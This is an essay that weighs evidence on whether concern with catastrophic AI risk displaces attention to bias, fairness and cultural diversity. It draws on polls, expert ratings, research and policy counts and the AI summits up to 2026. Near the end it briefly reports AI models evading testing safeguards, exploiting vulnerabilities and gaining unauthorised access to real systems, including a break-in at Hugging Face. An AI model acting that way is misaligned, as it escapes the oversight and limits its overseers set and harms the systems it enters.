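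The COVID-19 pandemic allowed psychologists to test the finite pool of worry on a much larger scale, because it gave almost everyone a new worry. Bosetti and Weber and their co-authors used it to test separately whether people have a finite pool of worry and a finite pool of attention. Throughout the pandemic, they asked people in three countries how much they attended to and worried about various threats, and they tracked tweets and news articles. As attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change and terrorism fell, but worry about them did not. People who worried more about the pandemic also tended to worry more about the climate, and the similarities they saw between the two threats only partly explain this.

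Evidence from Norway is less favourable to the view that worry has no limit. *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a ‘finite pool of worry’* (2022) compares answers from a representative panel of 7,998 people in January 2020, before the virus reached the country, and in January 2021. Worry about climate change fell slightly, especially among people born before 1980. The comparison cannot show that the pandemic caused the fall, because there was no group of Norwegians who spent that year without a pandemic. With a panel of that size, even a very small change can be statistically significant.

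Hoes and Gilardi asked people to judge how likely and how serious various harms were, which is closer to measuring worry than attention. Someone can still believe that biased hiring software is a serious problem while reading and talking about it less. If AI follows the pattern that Bosetti and Weber's team found, warnings of extinction could draw attention from present harms without making people think those harms are less serious. News coverage and parliamentary hearings depend on attention, so the critics' argument could still hold for both.

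### Messages and polls

If warnings of extinction dominated public concern about AI, they should move people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. The team came from the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI; the campaign agency Blue State; and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They wanted to find messages that would build public demand for regulation, and they write as people who were themselves "moved to action" by early warnings of mortal danger.

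The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four random messages, and the participant picked the most and least compelling. This method, known as maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk did worse, with existential risk last overall. Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract puts it last "across all demographics".

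This is good evidence that extinction is a weak campaign theme in the United States, at least as the team worded it. But none of the six themes was bias, transparency, freedom of expression or cultural diversity, so the test provides little evidence about the values that critics say safety displaces. Inequality was the closest theme, and it also did badly, although people aged 25 to 34 were more receptive to it. A campaigner against discriminatory algorithms might conclude from these results that messages about jobs and children are the main competitors for the public's sympathy. The test also can't show whether hearing one message reduces concern about the subject of another.

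When pollsters ask about each risk separately, the gap between extreme and everyday risks largely disappears. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Across all five countries, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues report that about 60% of people in various polls, including this one, said they were concerned about losing control of AI. They also cite polls in which the public considered catastrophe unlikely. People can evidently be concerned about an outcome they don't expect, which is one reason polls on AI risk seem to contradict each other.

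In a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same year, 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 77% were concerned that people would use it to stir up political chaos. Harms to public debate, which are close to the critics' concern for free expression, may therefore worry more people than job losses do.

Web searches give a rough idea of how years of warnings affected the public, which short experiments can't measure. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley Park summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were also near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides that followed conversations with chatbots. These figures make it hard to argue that extinction captivated the public. However, people can absorb a story from the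 news without searching for it, and the figures don't show how much people would have searched for bias or surveillance without the warnings.

AI as a whole also ranked low when the Seismic Foundation asked people about important problems, behind war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when the public pays little attention to an issue, elites and institutions largely determine policy on it. If so, public opinion is a poor guide to what has happened to official agendas on AI. A minister could drop fairness from a summit after briefings on pathogens, even if voters remained as worried about fairness as before. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

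### How experts rank the risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the judgements of 272 experts from 37 countries. The core team, from MIT and the University of Queensland, ran three rounds between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own.

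The list had 24 risks, and experts rated the severity only of those they knew about. For each risk they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), according to how likely each level was by 2030 if nobody took new measures against AI risks. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or, for example, the global collapse of democracy. These were the five risks with the highest average severity:

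| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) |

The five include neither unfair discrimination nor misalignment, which covers AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones and is the category closest to loss of control. Experts put the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment at about 17%, or 9% if governments and companies took pragmatic, cost-effective measures. Even with such measures, they gave each of the 24 risks, including discrimination, at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe.

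The top five are hard to sort into safety and ethics. Dangerous capabilities and weapons are typical frontier safety concerns. Power centralization, which includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, was among the main complaints in the Stochastic Parrots statement against the pause letter. False information is a harm that AI already causes. Only 0.05 points separate the first and fifth averages, so their exact order means little.

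Saeri and colleagues also asked all the experts to choose up to three risks that concerned them most, whether or not they had expertise in them. Unlike in the severity ratings, this limit meant that choosing one risk could leave no room for another. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization with 23.5% and disinformation and influence with 22.1%. The last category includes surveillance and automated censorship, so it overlaps with freedom of expression. Random choices would have given each risk at most 12.5%, and even the top risks received only about twice that, so the experts had no shared focus on catastrophe that could crowd out other concerns.

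The two rankings can differ a lot. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but twentieth by severity. One expert included unequal performance across groups among the three top concerns because biased systems already influence court risk assessments, organ allocation and medical triage. The severity scale gives no extra weight to harms that are already occurring.

The study's severity scale also builds in a judgement about how bad discrimination is. It counts "widespread to institutionalized discrimination" as substantial harm, the same level as between 1 and 99 deaths. Discrimination counts as catastrophic only if it amounts to global systemic oppression. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts to rate a risk that could cause several types of harm by the most severe one, so deaths from a biased medical system could raise the score for discrimination.

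One expert predicted a 70% chance of substantial harm from discrimination and a 30% chance of severe harm. That averages 3.3, not far below the top five, even though the expert saw no chance of catastrophe. Another gave the example of a formula that overestimates some patients' kidney function, so that they miss out on transplants. This expert asked whether to count all the resulting deaths or only those beyond the number expected under the most plausible alternative, such as an expensive blood test that the same patients might not get.

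Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried about AI than other experts. The study also has no earlier ratings to show whether concern about discrimination has fallen, and a low severity score could reflect a considered judgement as easily as neglect. The panel's membership may matter more than its scores for the dispute over cultural diversity. Of the 211 experts whose region the team recorded, 167 were in North America or Europe, three in Latin America and the Caribbean, and two in Africa.

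## Counts of research, funding, press coverage and policy documents

Papers, news articles, grants and official documents record what people did, which is closer to the critics' complaint than the worries people report in surveys. But someone has to decide which items count as safety and which as ethics, and a total for several years can't show whether one grew while the other shrank.

### Research papers

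Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers that 12 conferences published between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing in general, and three specialise in ethics or safety. They searched the papers for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to discard those whose main subject was neither safety nor ethics. That left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms and 609 both.

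The safety and ethics fields are therefore almost the same size by this count. Together they make up about 6% of the conferences' papers, so either could grow a great deal without shrinking the other.

The near-tie depends on the choice of conferences. FAccT and AIES, which specialise in ethics and society, supplied 1,349 of the 6,442 papers, while SaTML, which covers security and trustworthiness, supplied 112. Most of the 1,349 are probably ethics papers, in which case safety papers clearly outnumber ethics papers at the general conferences. Roytburg and Miller also excluded preprints and companies' technical reports, where much safety research appears.

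"Safety" also has a broad meaning here. The list of safety terms includes "existential risk" and "power-seeking", but also "jailbreaking", "explainability" and "AI robustness", so probably only a small part of the 2,874 papers are about catastrophe. Transparency, one of the five values that critics defend, counts towards both fields because "AI transparency" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list.

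These totals don't show displacement because they combine six years of data. They would look the same whether the number of ethics papers rose steadily or peaked in 2022 and then collapsed.

Roytburg and Miller focused more on who works with whom. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection, they found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed inside one field. The figure was 73.5% for collaborations involving a safety researcher and 68.2% for those involving an ethics researcher. These three percentages are exactly consistent with each other if they count only authors who work purely on safety or purely on ethics. In that case, the 83.1% leaves out the 2,328 authors (51% of the total) whose papers matched terms from both lists. If the remaining authors had chosen their collaborators at random, about half of their collaborations would have stayed inside one field, so the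 separation is real, but the 83.1% describes only this less mixed half of the researchers.

Other measures show a smaller gap. Roytburg and Miller counted how many co-authorship links separate pairs of researchers. Five links are enough to connect 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% expected if the labels were random. But five links connect only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so researchers in that field are also far apart from each other. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that the connection is fragile. But the figure is still 52.9% when the labels are shuffled at random.

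Separation between the two fields is not a sign that safety is displacing ethics. Fields whose members collaborate closely can still compete for the same posts. Displacement might even make the fields look less separate, because an ethics researcher who moved into safety for the money would have papers in both and be counted in the mixed group. Detecting displacement would require following individual researchers or departments from year to year to see whether their ethics output fell when safety funding arrived.

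Roytburg and Miller also think the divide has spread to policy, and they complain that international reports on AI safety largely neglect bias. They cite Bengio's 2025 report as an example, although the complaint fits the 2026 edition better.

### News and searches

Extinction gets less press coverage than the critics' argument would lead one to expect. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024 by 168 outlets in 27 countries. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to list the negative impacts described in each article, which produced 47,731 impacts from 16,312 articles. They sorted these into six categories, which were, from most to least common, societal risks, risks to legal rights, unsafe content, cognitive risks, existential risks and environmental risks.

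The ranking partly reflects how broad each category is, since many things can count as societal. Allaham and colleagues also retrieved only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, mostly because of paywalls and dead links, and ministers and their advisers may well read the paywalled newspapers. Like the conference totals, the ranking combines the months before and after the 2023 pause letter.

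In a second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) sorted articles from six countries by the categories of MIT's AI risk list. Socioeconomic and environmental risks received the most coverage overall, though much less in India and Israel than in the other four countries. Within the United States, left-leaning outlets wrote most about those risks and right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious use. Allaham and colleagues also cite a 2018 British study in which left-leaning outlets emphasised discrimination, bias and privacy, while right-leaning ones emphasised economics and national security. A fall in coverage of fairness could therefore come from a change in the political balance of the press, which is worth checking before blaming warnings of extinction.

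*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) coded argumentative texts from the Swedish debate on AI and found that the emphasis on short-term risks had grown since ChatGPT's release, while long-term risks were not very prominent. This is the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts. But Sweden had little discussion of long-term risks that could have distracted anyone, so the study is a weak test of what happens in countries where such discussion is common.

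Swoboda and colleagues argued that attention isn't always zero-sum, citing 2023 data that include Google searches from January 2022 onwards, which show what people chose to look up. The changes are given in standard deviations so that topics of very different popularity can be compared. Searches for copyright rose by 1.3 standard deviations between the months just after ChatGPT's release and the period after extinction became a major news story in spring 2023. Over the same period, searches for "AI ethics" rose by 1.0 and searches for algorithmic bias by 0.5, while searches for lethal autonomous weapons fell by 0.5.

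Searches about AI in general rose in those months, so the increases don't rule out crowding out. A statistical model that adjusted for general interest in AI gave mixed results. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright and 0.1 in searches for "AI ethics", but with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased systems. On these estimates, interest in copyright grew a lot but might have grown slightly more without the alarm about extinction. The model assumes that nothing else affected both kinds of search, which is implausible in a year with so much AI news.

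### Grants

In 2021, the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two major American funders of AI ethics, committed $3.07 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, AI for the People, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded. In 2023 they committed $3.28 million to the same three groups, an increase smaller than inflation over those two years. Ford made $2.43 million of the 2023 commitments in August, after the extinction statement, but foundations can take months to approve a grant, so the decisions may reflect priorities from before the statement.

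Funding for these groups therefore stayed roughly level. Their share of all spending on AI risks probably fell, since the British government alone put £100 million into its taskforce on advanced models that year. But British ministers weren't choosing between the taskforce and DAIR. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies pledged over $200 million, more than the taskforce received, to efforts on AI's current harms, though they set no timetable.

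These figures are three years old, and three grantees can't represent a field. A proper test would need yearly totals for both fields from foundations, governments and companies. It would also need rejected grant applications, because the clearest case of crowding out would be an ethics project that lost its grant to a safety project.

### American policy documents

The largest counts of policy documents use AGORA, an archive of AI laws, regulations, standards and similar texts. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University maintains it. Researchers at MIT worked with CSET to classify the documents by the risks they cover. They compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify more than 950. By April 2026, the collection had grown to over 1,000, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance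 Landscape*. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* contains the results.

The model scores every document on 24 risks, the same ones that Saeri and colleagues asked their experts about:

- A score of 1 means that the document doesn't mention the risk.
- A score of 2 means a brief mention, no longer than a few sentences, with no specific measures against the risk.
- A score of 3, or "good coverage", means explicit measures with clear procedures, which typically take at least a paragraph.

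Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, applied these scores to 684 US federal documents dated from January 2020 to 20 January 2026. They define a risk's breadth as the share of documents that mention it, and its depth as the share of those documents that give it good coverage.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Documents with good coverage | Depth |
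|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of transparency or interpretability | 163 | 23.8% | 72 | 44.2% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 | 32.5% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16.4% | 48 | 42.9% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 12.7% | 37 | 42.5% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 84 | 12.3% | 32 | 38.1% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 26.3% |
| Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | 16 | 2.3% | 0 | 0.0% |

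Dangerous capabilities appear in 36 more documents than unfair discrimination, but almost the same number of documents cover each topic well, with 40 for dangerous capabilities and 37 for discrimination. When federal officials and legislators bring up discrimination, they are somewhat more likely to say what someone must do about it than when they bring up dangerous capabilities. That difference would disappear if the model had wrongly rated just nine of the 37 discrimination documents as having good coverage.

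Transparency has the greatest breadth and depth of the seven risks in the table. AI pursuing its own goals, the idea behind most stories of a machine takeover, has less than half as many mentions as discrimination. This is hard to reconcile with the view that fear of a takeover dominates the federal agenda.

Cultural diversity has no category of its own. The nearest category is the devaluation of human effort, whose definition includes the "homogenization of cultural experiences", and no document covers that category well. The critics are right that Washington neglects cultural diversity, but a count like this can't show which concern, if any, took its place.

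Security is more likely than extinction to be the dominant concern in these texts. The risk that federal documents mention most often is that attackers will exploit weaknesses in AI systems (332 documents), and the sector they mention most often is national security (415 documents). The second count may be inflated, because AGORA lists some sections of acts as separate documents, so a long defence act could count several times.

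Breadth is the percentage of documents that mention a given risk. One document can mention all 24 risks, so the percentages don't have to add up to 100, and one can rise without another falling. A new bill about weapons can still lower the percentage of documents that mention bias, but it doesn't reduce their number. The figures also combine documents from three presidential terms, so a president who dropped discrimination from federal policy would barely affect the six-year total at first.

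AGORA usually leaves out laws that apply to everyone and don't mention AI. For example, the count doesn't include the general law that forbids American employers to reject applicants because of their race, though that law applies whether a manager or a program makes the decision. No comparable body of older law deals with AI systems that pursue their own goals. The count therefore understates legal protection against discrimination more than protection against loss of control. Legislators may also write less about biased AI because they think existing law covers it.

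Hung and colleagues face the same difficulty when they compare the documents with the Delphi experts' ratings. The experts considered finance and insurance extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, yet for every broad type of risk, fewer than 30% of the documents that cover it mention the sector. Banks and insurers already have to follow many rules that AGORA doesn't include, so the low percentages may not reflect a lack of regulation, as Hung's team accept.

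The count gives proposals the same weight as enacted laws, and minor provisions the same weight as major executive orders. The 37 documents with good coverage of discrimination could therefore include bills that never came to a vote. The count measures what federal officials and legislators wrote about, so it is more useful in a dispute about agendas than in one about people's rights.

The classification is uncertain too. Six documents are a small basis for choosing a model, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the model tends to mark a risk as covered when a text merely uses the language of governance. The initiative's earlier page, *AI Governance Map*, told readers not to rely on the high figure for "governance failure" because the model didn't identify that category reliably enough. The researchers also warn that most of the archive is American and doesn't represent the world, which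 is a serious limitation for critics in the Global Majority.

Researchers can also use the archive to study how far different aims share the same texts. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, wrote checklists for five policy aims, including safety and security, national security, and civil and human rights. They cut each document into overlapping 200-word passages, converted the passages and checklists into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measured how close each passage was to each checklist. They developed the method on 91 policies they had chosen as good examples of their kind, then tested it on 883 American documents from AGORA.

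They found that most documents serve several aims at once. Policies nominally about safety also score substantially on civil rights, which suggests that one document can address both. The method detects that a passage is about rights, but not whether it grants them or takes them away, so a high score doesn't show that a policy protects rights. For example, a clause exempting the police from a ban on biased systems could raise a law's score for civil rights.

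Safety and national security were the hardest to tell apart, partly because cybersecurity is on both checklists. The 20 model policies on safety scored an average of 53.3 out of 100 for safety and 54.7 for national security. When Carvão and colleagues had two commercial language models sort the AGORA documents by main aim, the results broadly matched their own for civil rights but not for the split between safety and national security. The choice of software therefore heavily affects whether such counts show safety policy, rather than security policy, displacing fairness.

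A smaller study is more favourable to the critics. In *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, Franklin (2026) scored 21 governance instruments on 29 kinds of risk, from 0 if the instrument ignored the risk to 3 if it contained both provisions and a way to enforce them. Franklin found economic and societal risks "almost entirely unaddressed", but the average across all the risks was only 0.64, less than the score for a bare mention. Governments that do so little about risks of any kind could do more about societal ones without giving up much elsewhere.

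### European policy documents

In Europe, ethical language did lose ground, mainly to legal language. *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) covers eight EU documents from 2019 to 2025. Software grouped the documents' sentences into 227 clusters by topic, and two experts on EU policy then interpreted them. About 14% of the clusters made too little sense to interpret, and the experts identified 100 themes in the rest.

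Before the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, the main themes were ethical AI, data governance, and risks, especially to vulnerable groups. Afterwards, the focus shifted to enforcement, documentation, risk assessment and the duties of companies that build, supply or use AI systems. The team describe this as a move from "aspirational ethical AI" to "operationalised legal AI".

The word "ethical" may take up a smaller share of the text while people gain more protection that they can enforce, which could be an improvement for someone who cares about non-discrimination. The first four documents are advice from an expert group, which nobody had to follow. The other four are the Act and the guidelines and code that help companies apply it. Discrimination is among the Act's key themes, and the 2025 guidelines on banned practices deal at length with surveillance, social scoring and vulnerable groups.

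Some themes did fade. "Diversity and inclusion" is a key theme only in the 2019 ethics guidelines. Golpayegani and colleagues also found that AI's environmental impact and the future of work received less attention after the Act. The 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models comes closest to what the critics describe, since its key themes include risk assessment, safety and security, and copyright, but not bias or discrimination. However, the code supplements a law that does cover discrimination, so the omission matters less than it would in a standalone document.

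Comparing ethics guidelines with a statute exaggerates the change, because a statute always covers enforcement in more detail. Studies that compare similar texts over time are better evidence. *Post-GPT Policy* (Kajava, Öhman and colleagues, 2025) examined European policy documents and media articles around the release of ChatGPT and the introduction of the AI Act. The risks that stood out were cybersecurity, the unequal distribution of computing power between regions, gaps in education and AI literacy, and the effects of large-scale harm. Another study compared debates in the US Congress and the European, Singaporean and Swiss parliaments before and after ChatGPT. Golpayegani's team read both studies as showing greater concern with AI literacy and ethical awareness after ChatGPT, the same period in which warnings of extinction became common.

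## The AI summits and the leaders' calls of 2026

Crowding out should be easier to see at a summit than in an archive of a thousand documents, because a summit lasts only a few days and its host chooses the subject. Governments have held four large AI summits since 2023, at Bletchley Park in England and then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. In autumn 2026, groups of national leaders issued two separate calls about frontier models. The emphasis moved from the safety of frontier models to adoption and inclusion in Paris, then back to safety in the second half of 2026. If attention to safety displaces fairness and cultural diversity, those values should have received more attention in Paris and New Delhi and less when the emphasis returned to safety.

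| | Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theme | Safety of frontier AI | Safe, innovative and inclusive AI | "Action", mainly adoption, with inclusion | "Impact", with a promise of AI for all |
| Who took part | 28 countries, the EU and non-governmental participants | Governments and leading AI companies | More than 100 countries | Political leaders, chief executives and a very large programme of speakers |
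| Who declined to sign | None of the countries present | China | The United States and the United Kingdom | The United States and China both signed |
| Rights, fairness and diversity | Human rights, fairness, accountability, transparency and bias, but not free expression or culture | Human rights and inclusion | Transparency, ethics, human rights and linguistic diversity | Inclusion was the theme, but speakers complained about missing women and languages |
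| Catastrophic risk | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models | Companies agreed to set red lines | Little beyond praise for the earlier summits | No longer the focus, according to a report of one session |

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

The British government convened the first summit to identify next steps for "the safe development of frontier AI", according to its *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The participants included the United States and China, as well as Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda. All of them agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

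The governments did consider ethics in this text. They noted that people already use AI in housing, employment, education and justice, and that it poses significant risks there. They listed human rights, transparency, fairness, accountability, bias mitigation and privacy among the matters that need attention, and affirmed "the necessity and urgency of addressing them". The text covers freedom of expression only by implication, as one of the "fundamental freedoms" the governments wanted to protect. It doesn't mention cultural diversity, although the governments wanted to help developing countries build up their own AI capabilities.

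They then said that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", especially through cyberattacks and biotechnology. They called understanding these risks "especially urgent" and did not mention extinction.

The two subjects differ most in what the governments decided to do about them. For the broad range of AI risks, they resolved to cooperate through existing international forums but set no programme of work. For frontier risks, they set an agenda: to build a shared scientific understanding, develop policies and tools for safety testing, support a research network and meet again in 2024. This part of the declaration mentions accountability and transparency again, but only in the narrower sense of encouraging developers to be open about how they plan to measure and control dangerous capabilities. That openness wouldn't help someone who was refused a flat by an algorithm.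 None of these promises was legally binding.

Before the summit began, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Amnesty International and the Trades Union Congress, Britain's federation of unions, wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They complained that the summit was a closed event that marginalised the workers and communities AI affects most. Their examples of harm included dismissal by algorithm and unfair profiling of loan applicants. The declaration's references to employment and fairness partly address the complaint about subjects, but no wording could address the complaint about who was included.

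Oliver Marsh of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, criticised the summit the following week. He argued in *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks* that making AI safe and fair depends largely on who has power. Workers in Kenya earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour labelling toxic content for ChatGPT, and residents of Quilicura in Chile faced a Google data centre that could worsen drought. These people had very little power to challenge the decisions that affected them. Marsh thought governments should give them attention, because the organisations that warn about frontier risks already have money, connections to technology companies and a story that appeals to journalists.

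To show the imbalance, Marsh compared the €113 million that technology companies spent lobbying the EU in a year with the roughly €2 million that one of the main philanthropic funds in the field spends on advocacy for rights and democracy. This gap is between industry and civil society, not between safety and ethics. Technology companies lobby about tax, copyright and competition as well as AI, and some of them lobby against safety rules.

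Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, defended the summit's theme by saying that global discussions had included no in-depth work solely on frontier AI. Marsh replied that many well-resourced organisations were working on that. Both could be right, since Donelan meant international discussions and Marsh meant research and campaign groups.

Marsh did not want governments to ignore speculative risks to national security, but he thought that testing only for frontier dangers would waste an opportunity. The companies had agreed at the summit to let governments test models, and he pointed out that this could help the EU check high-risk systems under its AI Act, which negotiators were then finishing. He also suggested that the new safety institutes examine environmental effects and the treatment of workers, and use citizens' assemblies to bring the public into AI development.

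Bletchley meets two of the three tests of crowding out fairly well. The neglect that critics described coincided with the new interest in frontier risk, and the British government's open choice of that theme is enough to explain it. The third test, whether fairness received less attention than it otherwise would have, is harder to meet. The summit was a new event, and Sunak's government might not have held one on welfare algorithms instead. The EU was also still negotiating a law that covered discrimination. The only clear loss to fairness was, at most, two days of ministers' attention, which it might not have received anyway.

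The governments at Seoul widened the stated aims without having to drop safety. They put safety, innovation and inclusivity in the title of their declaration and mentioned human rights and the digital divide in the text. The most specific promises, however, came from companies and concerned frontier models. TVC News, a Nigerian broadcaster, later described the summit's emphasis as "defining red-lines for the AI industry". Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, leading developers agreed to define the levels of severe risk they would consider intolerable, but they made no such commitment about how often a hiring system may wrongly reject women.

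### Paris without the word "safety"

France renamed the event the AI Action Summit when it hosted the third one on 10 and 11 February 2025. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that "action" meant adopting AI, and that President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism and opportunity rather than risk management.

The final statement included much that critics of Bletchley had asked for. The signatories wanted AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", as quoted in ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. They also listed human rights, gender equality and linguistic diversity as subjects for global discussion. According to an analysis on the website of eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on online trade, the statement emphasised short-term risks to jobs and consumers and contained a strong call to avoid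 market concentration. That call resembles the complaint about concentrated power in the 2023 Stochastic Parrots statement.

This time, the complaints came from people worried about safety. The columnist Parmy Olson wrote that you "had to squint to find anything safety related" and that the 799-word agreement did almost nothing to make the technology safer. The eTrade for all analysis declared the end of the "Bletchley AI safety narrative". It compared the organisations, researchers and activists who had built careers on AI safety to fact-checkers after Meta stopped using them.

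The speeches and the money suggest that business took safety's place at the summit, although the wording of the statement suggests that inclusion did. Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of investment in AI and to promote French technology. The American vice-president, J.D. Vance, said he was there "to talk about AI opportunity", not AI safety. Inclusion did get some money through Current AI, a partnership that funds AI in the public interest, which started at the summit with $400 million. That is a large sum for the field, but less than half of one per cent of the investment Macron announced. The comparison is rough, because investors, unlike philanthropists, expect their money back.

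About 60 countries signed the statement. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) gives 58, including China and India, and ITPro gives 61. The United States and the United Kingdom refused. The British government, which had hosted the first safety summit, said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't do enough to address national security. Vance, by contrast, had come to praise opportunity. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the London defence institute RUSI, concluded that the summit had revealed "deep fractures" in international governance.

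By the three tests, safety lost out in Paris. It received less attention than expected after Bletchley and Seoul, and the change came as governments were competing for investment. Industrial competition explains that loss better than any campaign for ethics, since the host and the most prominent guest both said they wanted to talk about opportunity. The signatories added a good deal of wording on the values that critics defend but no enforceable duties, so the summit left someone facing a biased hiring system no better protected.

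### Inclusion as a theme in New Delhi

India organised its February 2026 summit around inclusion, calling it the AI Impact Summit and promising AI for all. Many of the critics still objected, which suggests that safety had not been the main obstacle to inclusion. Digital Watch's *From Technical Safety to Societal Impact* (2026) records such objections in the transcript of a 20 February session organised by the Technology Policy Council of ACM, the international society of computing professionals.

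Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who had served on a UN advisory body on AI, complained that the summit was too big and had "not enough actual real debate about the core". She expected the closing declaration to be a platitude. She also argued that "if it's not diverse, it's not ethical". She said the organisers had left out half the population the day before, because almost all the political leaders and chief executives who spoke were men. She could remember only one woman among the chief executives.

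Jibu Elias, a researcher and activist, pointed out that India's tribal populations were missing out on the benefits of AI because major systems don't include their languages. Elias also described how companies manipulate local communities to build data centres, and exploit groundwater in regions that have little of it. Elias made these complaints about cultural diversity and justice at a summit where safety was not the main theme, which suggests that safety isn't the main reason either is neglected.

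This is only one session, and its organisers had invited people to criticise technical approaches to AI. Virginia Dignum, who chaired it, opened by saying that people too often frame safety as model alignment, benchmarks and the containment of frontier models. She argued that AI causes harm because it is embedded in institutional, economic and political systems. The technical conception of safety was evidently still strong enough in early 2026 for her to think it worth opposing.

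Several speakers wanted to broaden the idea of safety rather than replace it. Lourino Chemane, who leads work on Mozambique's national AI strategy, defined it as "the protection of people, not only systems" and wanted lawyers, social scientists and affected communities to help make policy. Yannis Ioannidis, ACM's president, disagreed in part. He distinguished the safety of the technology from the safety of its use and considered only the second a social issue. He would let technical work proceed freely and regulate the data that goes into a system and how people use it. On that view, ethics and technical safety deal with different things and needn't compete. However, a developer who chooses which languages to support is making a technical decision with social effects.

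Sara Hooker, co-founder of Adaption Labs, made the most practical proposal. She thought nobody can make a system safe for everyone, so developers should report which languages their models cover and what they haven't tested. This would be an ordinary safety disclosure that also serves cultural diversity.

According to the session report, attention had also shifted from existential risk at Bletchley to more practical matters of governance. The word "safety" had become unpopular in some places, and Hall said that an international network of government institutes had "measurement" in its name instead because of political preferences. When Tom Romanoff, ACM's policy director, polled the audience by show of hands, more people supported AI safety in the abstract than would back ways of enforcing it. Declarations about fairness also get more support than the means of enforcing them.

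### The Finnish and Norwegian call

Frontier safety returned to the leaders' agenda within months. At the G7 summit in Evian in June 2026, Macron urged wealthy democracies to work together on regulating advanced AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for an "international forum" to set guardrails (Newsday, 2026). Over the summer, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

On 21 September, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the office of Finland's president published. They wrote that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Their call has three parts:

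- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models cross capability thresholds.

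The text doesn't mention human rights, discrimination, freedom of expression or culture. The leaders wrote that people must develop and use AI "in line with international law", which includes human rights treaties. Campaigners can cite this, but it gives governments no new duties. The word "risks" is also broad enough that an independent evaluator could test for bias, though nothing requires one to.

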